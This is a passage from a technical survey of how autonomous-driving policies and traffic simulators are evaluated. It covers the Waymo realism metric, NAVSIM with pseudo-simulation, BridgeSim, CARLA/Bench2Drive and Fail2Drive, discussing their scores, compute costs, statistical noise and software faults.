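
Collisions and leaving the road are yes-or-no features with one value per rollout. If the recorded car has no collision and the simulated car has one in 2 of the 32 rollouts, the likelihood is 30/32, or 0.94. The realism score is a weighted average over all features. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights for the 2025 version:

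| Group | Feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Interaction | Collision | 0.25 |
| Interaction | Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Interaction | Time to collision | 0.10 |
| Map | Leaving the drivable area | 0.25 |
| Map | Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
| Map | Running a red light | 0.05 |

### The models that do well

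Most early entrants adapted trajectory-forecasting networks trained in open loop. Like nuPlan's imitation planners, these networks drifted into situations absent from their training data. Waymo's baseline of this kind scored 0.575 when it made a new forecast twice a second and 0.338 when it made one ten times a second, because each forecast built on the errors of the last. The 2023 winner was the only entry trained in closed loop.

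Next-token models such as SMART, which Hagedorn and colleagues put into nuPlan, now lead. These models use a fixed list of typical half-second movements, called tokens, made by grouping recorded ones. For each road user, the network gives every token a probability based on the road user's past, the nearby map and the other road users. The simulator draws one token for each road user and updates the scene, and does this 16 times to cover eight seconds. The draws are random, so the 32 rollouts differ.

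*Closed-loop fine-tuning* adds a second round of training. In the best-known method, CAT-K, the network produces its own rollouts, and each step uses whichever of its few most probable movements is closest to the recording. The network then learns which movement leads back towards the recording from a slightly wrong position. The original data contain few examples of such corrections.

Two teams used the realism score itself as a training reward. Pei and colleagues trained SMART-R1 this way, alternating reward training with closed-loop fine-tuning because reward training alone made the network lose some of what it had learned from recordings. The score is computed for a set of rollouts, not for each one, so Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, reward each rollout according to how much the set's score falls when they leave it out.

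Diffusion models, the kind that generates nuPlan-R's traffic, score lower, and Pei and colleagues consider them inefficient and weak at interaction, but testers can steer them. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a related model that scores 0.7145 and lets a tester make individual road users more cautious or slower.

| Traffic | Movement | Interaction | Map | Realism score |
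|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps speed and heading | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.3985 |
| SceneDiffuser (diffusion) | 0.430 | 0.768 | 0.776 | 0.7030 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.417 | 0.782 | 0.814 | 0.7200 |
| SMART (next-token) | 0.485 | 0.809 | 0.915 | 0.7814 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.493 | 0.811 | 0.918 | 0.7846 |
| TrajTok (next-token, 2025 winner) | 0.489 | 0.812 | 0.921 | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.920 | 0.7858 |
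| The recording, copied 32 times | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.8330 |

The SMART and TrajTok rows come from Pei and colleagues, and the others from Lu and colleagues. The figures for the recording and the two diffusion models predate the red-light feature. This matters little for the comparison, because VBD reaches only 0.7375 even with a perfect red-light score, which Ahmadi and colleagues assume for every model in their table. They give their own model, RLFTSim, 0.7867 on the same assumption, which adds about 0.001 to the leading models' scores. Without it, RLFTSim and SMART-R1 are tied.

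The leading models' scores are thus within 0.005 of each other. They are also closer to the ceiling than the remaining gap of 0.047 suggests. A perfect simulator would score below 0.8330, because some of its rollouts would show other things these people might have done. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that the scores have levelled off partly because of flaws in the metric.

### What a rollout costs

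The challenge does not measure running time, because entrants run their models themselves. The leading networks are small, at 7 to 10 million parameters, and can be roughly compared by how many passes through the network they need. SMART needs two passes per simulated second. Lu and colleagues' model takes ten passes to generate 1.6 seconds of simulation, or about six per simulated second, and needs twice as many passes when a tester steers it.

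If one pass took 10 milliseconds, SMART would use 0.02 GPU-seconds per simulated second, about a hundredth of the earlier illustrative figure for a camera-based test. The full test set, with 32 rollouts per scene, contains about 3,200 hours of simulated traffic and would take 63 GPU-hours. SUMO, an open-source rule-based traffic simulator, uses far fewer parameters and even less computation, and scores 0.653 on the 2024 version of the metric, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

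### Ordinary driving and faulty labels

Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings contain few crashes or close calls. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, checked 5,000 scenes from the training data and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and a departure from the road in 16.3%. Nearly all of these collisions are probably labelling errors, such as boxes drawn slightly too large. A model therefore loses points when it avoids a crash that exists only in the labels.

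Cornelisse measured the effect with an artificial driver that copied the recordings exactly, except that it never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, far below an exact copy with the errors left in. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which measurement noise made a recorded car appear to touch the road boundary and a safer model scored much worse because it stayed clear. A manual review found such cases in about 6% of scenes.

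An error-free driver shouldn't get full marks in a test of human likeness. Real drivers get distracted, and Montali and colleagues warn that entrants who filter out every collision are removing a real part of human behaviour. But if most recorded collisions are labelling errors, matching their frequency doesn't make simulated drivers fail as people do.

Scoring collisions as yes or no makes this worse. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of 32 otherwise perfect rollouts, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every step of a single rollout barely changed the score.

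A high score is therefore good evidence that simulated speeds, gaps and lane-keeping resemble ordinary traffic in the places Waymo recorded, but poor evidence of how often a careless driver would hit the ego vehicle. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a fine-tuned SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more and completed its task less often than agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored up to 0.725.

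### Reactions that nobody recorded

Log replay has the highest score in the table, even though it can't react to anything. It wins because the entrant also controls the ego vehicle, and the scoring compares that vehicle with the recording too. The challenge never tests how a traffic model responds to a car that behaves differently from the recorded one.

Learned traffic could still react well. Even if nobody merged in a given scene, other recordings show plenty of drivers merging and others letting them in, and the model has to apply what it learned from those recordings here. This is harder for behaviour that is rare in all the recordings, such as a car that stops dead on a clear road because its software has detected an obstacle that isn't there.

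*ReactSim-Bench* tests this on 2,636 nuPlan scenes. A planner proposes paths for the ego vehicle that differ from the recording, such as an earlier merge, another turn or a sudden stop. The benchmark includes only paths that are physically possible and that put pressure on the surrounding traffic, and manual checks confirmed that reasonable drivers could avoid a crash. The ego vehicle follows the chosen path whatever the others do. With log replay, it is involved in a collision in 83% of the scenes.

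The table gives the average number of road users per scene that collide with the ego vehicle and are at fault. The last column shows the result when the traffic model also drives the ego vehicle, as in Waymo's challenge.

| Traffic | Ego vehicle departs from the recording | Traffic model drives the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | – |
| CTG (diffusion) | 0.620 | 0.253 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.228 | 0.082 |
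| MTR (trajectory forecasting) | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.013 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.143 | 0.010 |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.010 |

Every learned model reacts to some extent, and the next-token models avoid about 85% of the collisions that occur with replay. But they collide 11 to 15 times as often as they do when they control both sides of the encounter. Fine-tuning with CAT-K raises SMART's realism score but does not improve its reactions. MTR matches the recordings worst of the six models but has almost as few collisions as the best.

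The developers conclude that more realistic traffic doesn't necessarily react better. This holds for those comparisons, though the three most realistic models, all next-token models, also have the fewest near misses. Updating the traffic more than once a second generally helped in *ReactSim-Bench*, because the model received the ego vehicle's actual movements sooner, but in Waymo's early tests frequent updates lowered the realism score. Ahmadi and colleagues concede that half-second tokens may make their traffic slow to respond.

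The collision counts overstate the problem for ordinary testing, because every scene is a conflict and the ego vehicle never yields, whereas most driving policies would. They also fail to capture overcautious driving, since simulated drivers who braked hard whenever the ego vehicle came near would have almost no collisions. *ReactSim-Bench* measures whether a reaction is safe, legal and physically possible, but not whether a person would have reacted that way.

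Later attempts to judge reactions have the same gap. *ReactDrive* (2026) evaluates its video-generating world model with estimated collision rates and human raters, who preferred its road users' reactions to those of competing models. Raters can spot an absurd reaction, but they have no real one to compare it with. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) obtains a true answer by running the same scene in CARLA twice with different ego movements. But the other road users repeat their movements exactly in the second run, so the answer shows what the car would have seen, not how anyone would have responded. To learn how people would respond, researchers would have to make the same unusual manoeuvre in front of many real drivers, for instance on a test track, and compare the spread of their responses with the model's.

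## NAVSIM: scoring a short plan without closing the loop

nuPlan and the Waymo challenge work with positions, so neither can test an end-to-end policy, which needs camera images. As soon as a simulated car leaves the recorded path, a renderer has to supply those images, and rendering takes computing time and adds errors of its own. NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, avoids the problem by stopping early. The policy receives real images from one recorded moment and plans four seconds of driving, and NAVSIM scores that plan without giving the policy any further input.

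### The case for a single query

Before NAVSIM, many researchers compared end-to-end policies on nuScenes, an object-detection dataset, by measuring the distance between the planned path and the human's. Dauner and colleagues had already found that such distances poorly predict how a planner drives in nuPlan's closed loop. nuScenes was also a weak test because about 75% of its scenes involve trivial straight driving. A small network that received only the car's own motion, with no images, matched the best published policies.

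All four researchers from that 2023 comparison then helped build NAVSIM. *NAVSIM* (2024) argues that a test can need as little compute as open-loop evaluation and still score safety and progress instead of resemblance to a human driver. The images are real, so a policy trained on real photographs faces no rendering gap. The policy runs once per scene, scenes can be scored in parallel, and a deterministic policy gets the same score every time.

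NAVSIM's low compute requirements also let more teams take part. Its first contest, in 2024, drew 463 entries from 143 teams. The benchmark made it possible to compare designs that researchers had previously tested only in CARLA or only on nuScenes. TransFuser, which trains in a day on one GPU, and PARA-Drive, which needed 80 GPUs for three days, both scored 84.0 out of 100.

### From one moment to a score

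NAVSIM's scenes come from OpenScene, a smaller version of the nuPlan recordings with 120 hours of driving at two frames per second. The policy receives images from eight cameras, a lidar scan, the car's speed and acceleration, up to 1.5 seconds of earlier frames, and a command to go left, straight or right. NAVSIM derives the command from the lane map. Earlier tests often took it from the end of the human's recorded path, which revealed part of the path the policy was supposed to plan.

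The policy returns a four-second path. A controller and a simple vehicle model then carry it out in steps of a tenth of a second on a map seen from above, while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The policy can't revise its plan along the way. The result is the PDM score, a shortened form of nuPlan's closed-loop formula:

$$\text{PDM score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

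*NC* and *DAC* are nuPlan's penalties for causing a collision and for leaving the drivable area, and either can bring the scene's score to zero. *EP* is progress along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed achieves in the same scene. *TTC* and *C* are tests of time to collision and comfort, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as in nuPlan.

Suppose the car is about to turn right, and PDM-Closed covers 20 metres in the four seconds. A plan that covers 16 metres without trouble scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. A plan that covers all 20 metres but passes a crossing pedestrian too closely scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A plan that creeps forward 4 metres scores (1 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.67, so a timid plan is penalised less than a near miss, as in nuPlan. A plan that cuts the corner and ends up on the pavement scores zero.

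Turns are common in the test because NAVSIM removes easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that holds its speed and heading scores 79, against 91 for the human driver. NAVSIM drops every scene where the constant-speed car scores above 80. It also drops scenes where the human scores below 80, since these often contain labelling errors. On the 12,000 test scenes that remain, the constant-speed car scores 20.6, a network given no images scores 65.6, and the human scores 94.8.

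The best policies now score almost as high as the human driver. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes DrivoR, a camera-based policy that scores 94.6 with extra simulated training data. These scores cover only the first four seconds, though, and the policy never has to respond to the consequences of its plan, so its errors can't compound. For this reason, the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics.

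*NAVSIM* compares the PDM score with nuPlan's closed-loop score, using 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenes. For all five planner types, the PDM score tracked the closed-loop score better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. Part of this agreement arises because the PDM and closed-loop scores share most of their formula and all of their labels. Shortening the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to 4, the length of the plan, also increased the agreement. The paper warns that a high PDM score does not always imply a high closed-loop score, and it recommends testing in CARLA as well.

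### Pseudo-simulation: later moments rendered in advance

The second version of NAVSIM adds a limited test of what happens after the first plan. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) prepare images from positions the car might reach four seconds later and have the policy plan again from each.

Cao and colleagues choose these places before they know anything about the policy under test. They place candidates every half metre sideways, up to 2 metres on each side of the point the human driver reached after four seconds. Along the road, the candidates are 5 metres apart, from the shortest possible stopping distance to the farthest point the car could reach. Each candidate gets a heading and a recent motion from a similar human drive, and they discard those that start in a collision or off the road.

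The images come from a reconstruction of the scene, built from a single recorded drive with 3D Gaussian splatting, a method that represents a scene as a very large number of soft coloured blobs. An average scene in the public test has 12 extra views. Other vehicles now follow the IDM car-following rule, while pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

The score multiplies the result from the real images, $s_1$, by a weighted average of the results from the rendered views:

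$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w_i\, s_2^{(i)}, \qquad \hat w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.1$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of view *i* and $\hat x$ is the point where the policy's first plan ended, both in metres. Suppose the plan ended 0.2 metres from view A and 0.3 metres from view B. Ignoring more distant views, A gets 56% of the weight and B 44%. If the policy scores 0.9 from A but leaves the road from B and scores 0 there, the weighted average is 0.51. Multiplying this by a first-stage score of 0.92 gives a total of 0.47.

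The weights always add up to one, so only the views' relative closeness counts. A plan that ends 2 metres short of the nearest view still gets its second score from that view, as if the car had arrived there.

The score for each stage also has more parts than before. It penalises running red lights and driving against traffic, and it rewards keeping to a lane. A violation does not count if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, for instance by crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. Cao and colleagues concede that this could hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

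The test of pseudo-simulation covered 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. Each was scored both by pseudo-simulation and by eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan. The correlation between the two scores was 0.89, against 0.83 for a single-stage test, so a straight-line fit from the pseudo-simulation score accounts for about 80% of the variation in nuPlan scores, up from about 70%. The planners ranged from ones that hold a constant speed to PDM-Closed, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, so the result is weaker evidence that pseudo-simulation can correctly rank two planners of similar quality.

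None of the 83 planners uses camera images, because nuPlan doesn't supply any, so the correlation tests the choice of places and the weighting but not the rendering. Cao and colleagues checked the rendering separately by giving rendered copies of the original moments to LTF, a camera-only version of TransFuser trained only on real images. Its accuracy at marking roads, pavements and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0.

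From the displaced views, the planning score dropped to 44.2, while the accuracy at marking the scene hardly changed (36.9). Cao and colleagues conclude that the score dropped because the policy handles unfamiliar positions badly, not because of the rendering. This is plausible, but there are no real photographs from those positions to confirm it.

The new test leaves far more room for improvement. In March 2026, LTF scored 25.1 on its 450 difficult scenes, DrivoR scored 54.5, and PDM-Closed, which receives exact positions, led with 56.6. Some papers apply the new formula to the old test scenes without the second stage, a practice Cao and colleagues discourage. The resulting scores are near 90 and don't measure the same thing as scores on the new test.

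### What the shortcut saves

Pseudo-simulation needs 13 policy runs per scene, one on the real images and 12 on rendered ones, while an eight-second nuPlan drive needs 80. Cao and colleagues therefore report a sixfold reduction. The scenes they used for the correlation had 17 rendered views each on average, so the reduction there was smaller, about four and a half fold.

The table uses the illustrative rates from the opening section, 100 milliseconds per policy run and 20 milliseconds per rendered image, for a car with six cameras. It leaves out the traffic, which follows recordings or simple rules and needs no GPU.

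| Test | Policy runs per scene | Images rendered during the test | GPU-seconds per simulated second | 450 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version (4 s) | 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 45 seconds |
| Pseudo-simulation (two stages of 4 s) | 13 | 0 | 0.16 | 10 minutes |
| Closed loop, 2 plans a second (8 s) | 16 | 96 | 0.44 | 26 minutes |
| Closed loop, 10 plans a second (8 s) | 80 | 480 | 2.2 | 2.2 hours |

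Pseudo-simulation saves few policy runs compared with a closed loop that plans only twice a second, and most of its advantage comes from rendering the images beforehand. It can also process all 13 runs in parallel, whereas a closed loop needs each plan to compute the next image.

Rendering beforehand requires reconstructing each scene, which takes one to two hours, so 450 scenes take 450 to 900 hours. A closed-loop simulator that works from reconstructions would also need this time, but the first version of NAVSIM doesn't. Its whole test of 12,000 scenes would take 20 GPU-minutes, at 0.1 GPU-seconds per scene.

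### BridgeSim: the same policies in a closed loop

A test that takes little compute is useful only if the policies that do well in it also drive well. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let policies trained for NAVSIM drive in simulation. Their platform rebuilds 421 of NAVSIM's hard scenes in MetaDrive, a lightweight game-engine simulator, and renders new images as the car moves. The policies make a new plan every half second. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by NAVSIM's extended score (without its progress term) averaged over the drive. In eight-second drives with replayed traffic, the human's recorded drive scored 91.1, while the policies LTF and DrivoR scored 50.1 and 42.8.

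Zhao and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. One is the change in images, since the policies were trained on photographs and now receive computer graphics. The researchers kept the car on its recorded path and changed only the images, and the planned paths became much worse. They then trained a separate network on pairs of real and rendered versions of the same frames to convert the features the policy extracts from a rendered image into those it would extract from the real one. This recovered most of the lost planning quality.

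The other cause, which they consider the main one, is a mismatch between what the policy learned to optimise and what driving requires. Many of these policies propose a set of four-second plans and pick one with a learned scorer. The scorer rates each plan as if the car would follow it to the end and other traffic would not react. In a closed loop, the car follows only the first half second of the chosen plan before the policy picks a new one.

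Suppose an obstacle lies ahead and the scorer gives 0.90 to passing on the left and 0.89 to passing on the right. Half a second later a small change in the image reverses the order, and then another change reverses it back. Both plans are good, but a car that keeps switching between them drives straight at the obstacle.

Zhao and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping the proposed plans the same and choosing among them with the policy's learned scorer in one run and the benchmark's true score in the other. The gap between the two runs widened markedly once the drive lasted longer than the plan's four seconds. They also correlated the score from NAVSIM's second version with the closed-loop score over drives of 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The open-loop score predicted the closed-loop one at 4 seconds, but the correlation fell steeply on longer drives. The calculation used only about five policies,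 so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction fits what NAVSIM's developers found when they shortened nuPlan's drives.

Comparing two related policies gives more direct evidence of the mismatch. DiffusionDriveV2 is DiffusionDrive with extra training that uses an open-loop score as the reward. It scores higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM but lower in BridgeSim, at 29.8 against 43.3.

### A repair that uses the test's own score

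Zhao and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not change the policy's weights. It combines the image conversion with two changes to how the policy chooses a plan. A new scorer rates each proposed plan only over the four seconds it covers, and the car keeps following its previous plan unless a new one scores higher, which stops the switching.

With IDM traffic, this raised DiffusionDriveV2's score from 31.9 to 54.0, a gain of 22 points, which Zhao and colleagues report as "up to 22%". With replayed traffic, the three policies they tried gained more, between 25 and 32 points.

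These gains overstate what better selection alone can do. The new scorer calculates NAVSIM's own safety terms, assuming it has an accurate map and the speeds and accelerations of surrounding road users. The repaired policy has information that the original had to work out from images, and it optimises nearly the same quantity the test measures, as PDM-Closed does in nuPlan. The ride also became rougher, with DiffusionDrive's score for continuing smoothly from its previous motion falling from 91.6 to 36.2.

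### Checks in other simulators

BridgeSim's images are computer graphics, so a test with more realistic images is a useful check. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, ran several policies in AlpaSim, which renders scenes reconstructed from real drives. AlpaSim scores run from 0 to 1, and a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route. The table shows these results beside those from BridgeSim.

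| Driver | NAVSIM, first version | BridgeSim, 8 s, replayed traffic | AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's recording | 94.8 | 91.1 | – |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 42.8 | 0.349 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | – | 0.331 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | – | 0.185 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | – | 0.907 |
| TransFuser | 84.0 | 41.5 | – |
| LTF | 83.8 | 50.1 | – |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 64.8 | 0.377 |

Lao Siji is a version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, that Gao and colleagues trained further on drives inside AlpaSim, which gave it an advantage in that simulator. Among the other four policies with an AlpaSim score, openpilot has the lowest NAVSIM score and the highest AlpaSim score. DrivoR scored zero in 217 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes, and in 140 of those it had left the road or its route, the kind of failure that builds up from small steering errors.

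*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for NAVSIM. It collected published scores for eight policy designs on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA with reactive traffic. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90, while distance from the human path showed no significant link in a similar comparison.

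The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues compared designs, which researchers usually train separately for each of these two benchmarks, whereas Gao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues moved a trained network from one benchmark to the other. A good NAVSIM score may therefore show that a design learns well without showing that the particular network can drive.

Wang and colleagues found that NAVSIM's progress term correlated most strongly with the Bench2Drive score (0.83) and its collision term only weakly (0.45). Collisions matter on both benchmarks, but all eight designs scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that term, which leaves little variation to correlate. SafeDrive had the largest reversal, ranking third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. Their figures don't support this, because Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 overtook SafeDrive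 despite making less progress on NAVSIM.

### Agreement with a simulator and agreement with the road

All of these studies compare one simulated score with another. Cao and colleagues state that they neither demonstrate nor claim a correlation with real-world driving, and nuPlan's closed-loop score, their yardstick, has no established link to the road either. Even a good link would leave a lot open. If NAVSIM's score correlates with nuPlan's at $r_1$ and nuPlan's with real driving at $r_2$, the correlation between NAVSIM and real driving can lie anywhere in the range

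$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With the measured 0.89 and an assumed 0.8 for nuPlan and the road, the range runs from 0.44 to 0.99.

BridgeSim and AlpaSim are also simulators, so a low score there doesn't prove that a policy would fail on a street. Openpilot, the only policy in the table that Gao and colleagues describe as a production model, comes last on NAVSIM. The score is partly fair, since openpilot can't turn at intersections and NAVSIM's scenes include many turns. But it is a poor guide to how well openpilot keeps its lane and follows the car ahead, which is its job on real roads.

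## CARLA and Bench2Drive: driving from rendered cameras in a game-engine world

NAVSIM can use real photographs because its car never leaves the recorded scene. CARLA, an open-source simulator, instead renders a hand-built town from the car's current position, so the car can drive anywhere in it. The simulator, introduced in *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), comes with free street layouts, buildings and vehicles, and lets testers choose the car's sensors and the weather.

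CARLA consists of a server and a client, as *CARJAN* (2025) explains. The server runs the physics and rendering on Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine, and the client, a Python program, sets up the scene and controls the other road users. The simulation usually advances in steps of a twentieth of a second. At each step the policy receives the rendered camera and lidar data, the car's speed, and a navigation hint, either a command such as "turn left" or a point farther along the route. Most end-to-end policies output a short path. A small controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the physics engine moves the car.

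Unlike a recording, CARLA can render images from any position, and its other cars react to the ego vehicle, although they follow hand-written rules and share the weaknesses of the IDM cars in nuPlan. Testers can also script dangerous situations and repeat them as often as they like. For example, they can have a pedestrian step out from behind a parked van when the ego vehicle is 20 metres away from it, in rain or at dusk.

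Runs with the same town, route and script can still differ. CARLA's developers wrote in the notes to *release 0.8.2* (2018) that experiments are "reproducible, but not entirely deterministic". Tiny differences in the physics can decide whether the car clips the van, and a crash changes the rest of the drive.

CARLA's drawback is its limited realism. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe its images as cartoon-like, and its roads have no potholes or uneven bricks. AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes look more like photographs.

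### Bench2Drive: one problem per route

Jia and colleagues built Bench2Drive, now the most widely used CARLA benchmark, because the older ones were hard to interpret. Longest6, for example, has 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, and each stages one situation, such as a car cutting in or a construction site blocking the lane. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, with five routes for each.

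The main result is the driving score, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{driving score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

$R_i$ is the percentage of route *i* that the car completes, and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty for one infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the route's score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. Because penalties multiply, five minor collisions with vehicles on one long, completed route cut its score to 8, whereas one such collision on each of five short, completed routes leaves each at 60. The success rate counts only routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. A policy that completed every route but hit one vehicle on each would have a driving score of 60 and a success rate of zero.

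### The best policy is close to the ceiling

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) ran eight driving policies on all 220 routes. Two of them, PDM-Lite and CaRL, receive exact positions from the simulator, and the other six drive from sensors.

| Policy | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | 96.59 | 91.19% |
| TFv6 | 94.47 | 85.91% |
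| SimLingo | 87.68 | 71.23% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.17 | 70.00% |
| CaRL | 81.82 | 57.27% |
| Orion | 75.33 | 51.14% |
| VAD | 46.18 | 17.89% |
| UniAD | 37.58 | 10.96% |

TFv6, the latest version of TransFuser, has a driving score 2 points below that of PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that knows where everything is. Driving score therefore leaves little room to distinguish the best policies on Bench2Drive. Success rate leaves a bit more, since TFv6 fails about 31 routes and PDM-Lite about 19. Most published policies score lower than TFv6. In June 2026, AlignDrive was first on CARLA Leaderboard's *Bench2Drive* page with 89.07, and the next three policies scored between 86.28 and 86.87.

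Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found two faults in Bench2Drive's software, so the table's scores for UniAD and VAD come from a corrected version. One fault is in the default controller, which computes one steering angle towards the policy's own path and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the second whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its path. The designers meant this to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios it replaced the policy's steering in more than half of the steps.

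On a ten-route subset, switching this off cut UniAD's driving score from 53.42 to 19.76, so much of that score had come from the controller. VAD's score hardly changed (52.37 to 52.49). For comparison, a policy that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target point scored 48.57.

The other fault is in the target point, which was typically 5 metres ahead of the car in UniAD's training data but 65 metres ahead in the test. Restoring the shorter distance raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. Both corrections change what a score means without changing the simulated world. Of the eight, only UniAD and VAD send their paths to the default controller, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not check whether the other six have mismatched target points.

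Bench2Drive's comfort score is worse. It divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits taken from nuPlan. A stationary car always passes, but a moving car almost never does, partly because the program compares turning speeds in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the speeds appear 57 times too high. Across the eight policies, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. Fixing the programming errors and scoring comfort per stretch of road reduced the correlation to 0.06.

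### GPU time, and how much a score moves by itself

A full Bench2Drive evaluation took Jia and colleagues between 24 GPU-hours (four A6000 cards for six hours) and 384 GPU-hours (eight H800 cards for two days). The routes total 33 kilometres, or 1.8 hours of driving at an average of 5 m/s, so each simulated second takes roughly 13 to 210 GPU-seconds. The illustrative rate in the opening section, adjusted to CARLA's 20 steps a second, would give 4.5 GPU-seconds. Heavier networks explain part of the difference. Some of the rest is probably overhead, since the GPU waits while CARLA loads towns and computes physics, and policies that get stuck take longer than 5 m/s implies. According to LEAD's *FAQ*, which the developers of TFv6 maintain, about a tenth of attempts to start CARLA fail.

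The same page gives typical differences between repeated runs of one policy: 1 to 2 points of driving score on Bench2Drive, and 5 to 7 on a version of Longest6, where the routes are few and long. If 1.5 points is the standard deviation on Bench2Drive, two policies that each ran once must differ by

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.5 \approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Three runs of each policy reduce this to 2.4 points and triple the bill. On Longest6, with a standard deviation of 6, the threshold for single runs is about 17 points. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' gap between TFv6 and PDM-Lite falls below the single-run threshold, and the gaps between second, third and fourth place on the public leaderboard are far below it.

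A real difference in score can come mostly from the controller rather than the network. According to LEAD's *Known Issues* page, a better-tuned controller raised an older TransFuser's score by 5 to 7 points in early experiments. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a single trained policy that scores from 69.5 to 74.3, depending on how cautiously its controller picks a speed. So a lead of less than about 7 points over a policy with a different controller is weak evidence for a better network.

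SimLingo's published score is 85.1 and Orion's is 77.8, a gap of about 7 points. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran the released networks, SimLingo scored higher than published and Orion scored lower, which widened the gap to 12 points.

The choice of routes also adds uncertainty. A policy that succeeds on 85% of 220 routes has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. A tester who treats two policies' results as independent therefore needs a gap of nearly 7 points in success rate to claim that one would beat the other on a fresh set of similar routes. This threshold is somewhat too strict, because both policies drive the same routes and tend to fail on the same hard ones.

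### Fail2Drive: the same road with one thing changed

This statistical care doesn't help if a policy has memorised the test. Developers typically train CARLA policies on the same kinds of scripted situations, with the same 3D models of cones and cars, that later appear in the benchmark. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for memorisation with 100 pairs of routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or ordinary driving. The other has the same location and traffic but adds one of 17 kinds of alteration, such as a zebra walking across the road in place of a pedestrian, or a car parked at an odd angle.

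| Policy | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (exact positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

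The average success rate of the seven learned policies falls from 63% to 48%, a relative drop of 22.8%. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based expert to handle the new situations, and its success rate barely drops, so the altered routes are solvable.

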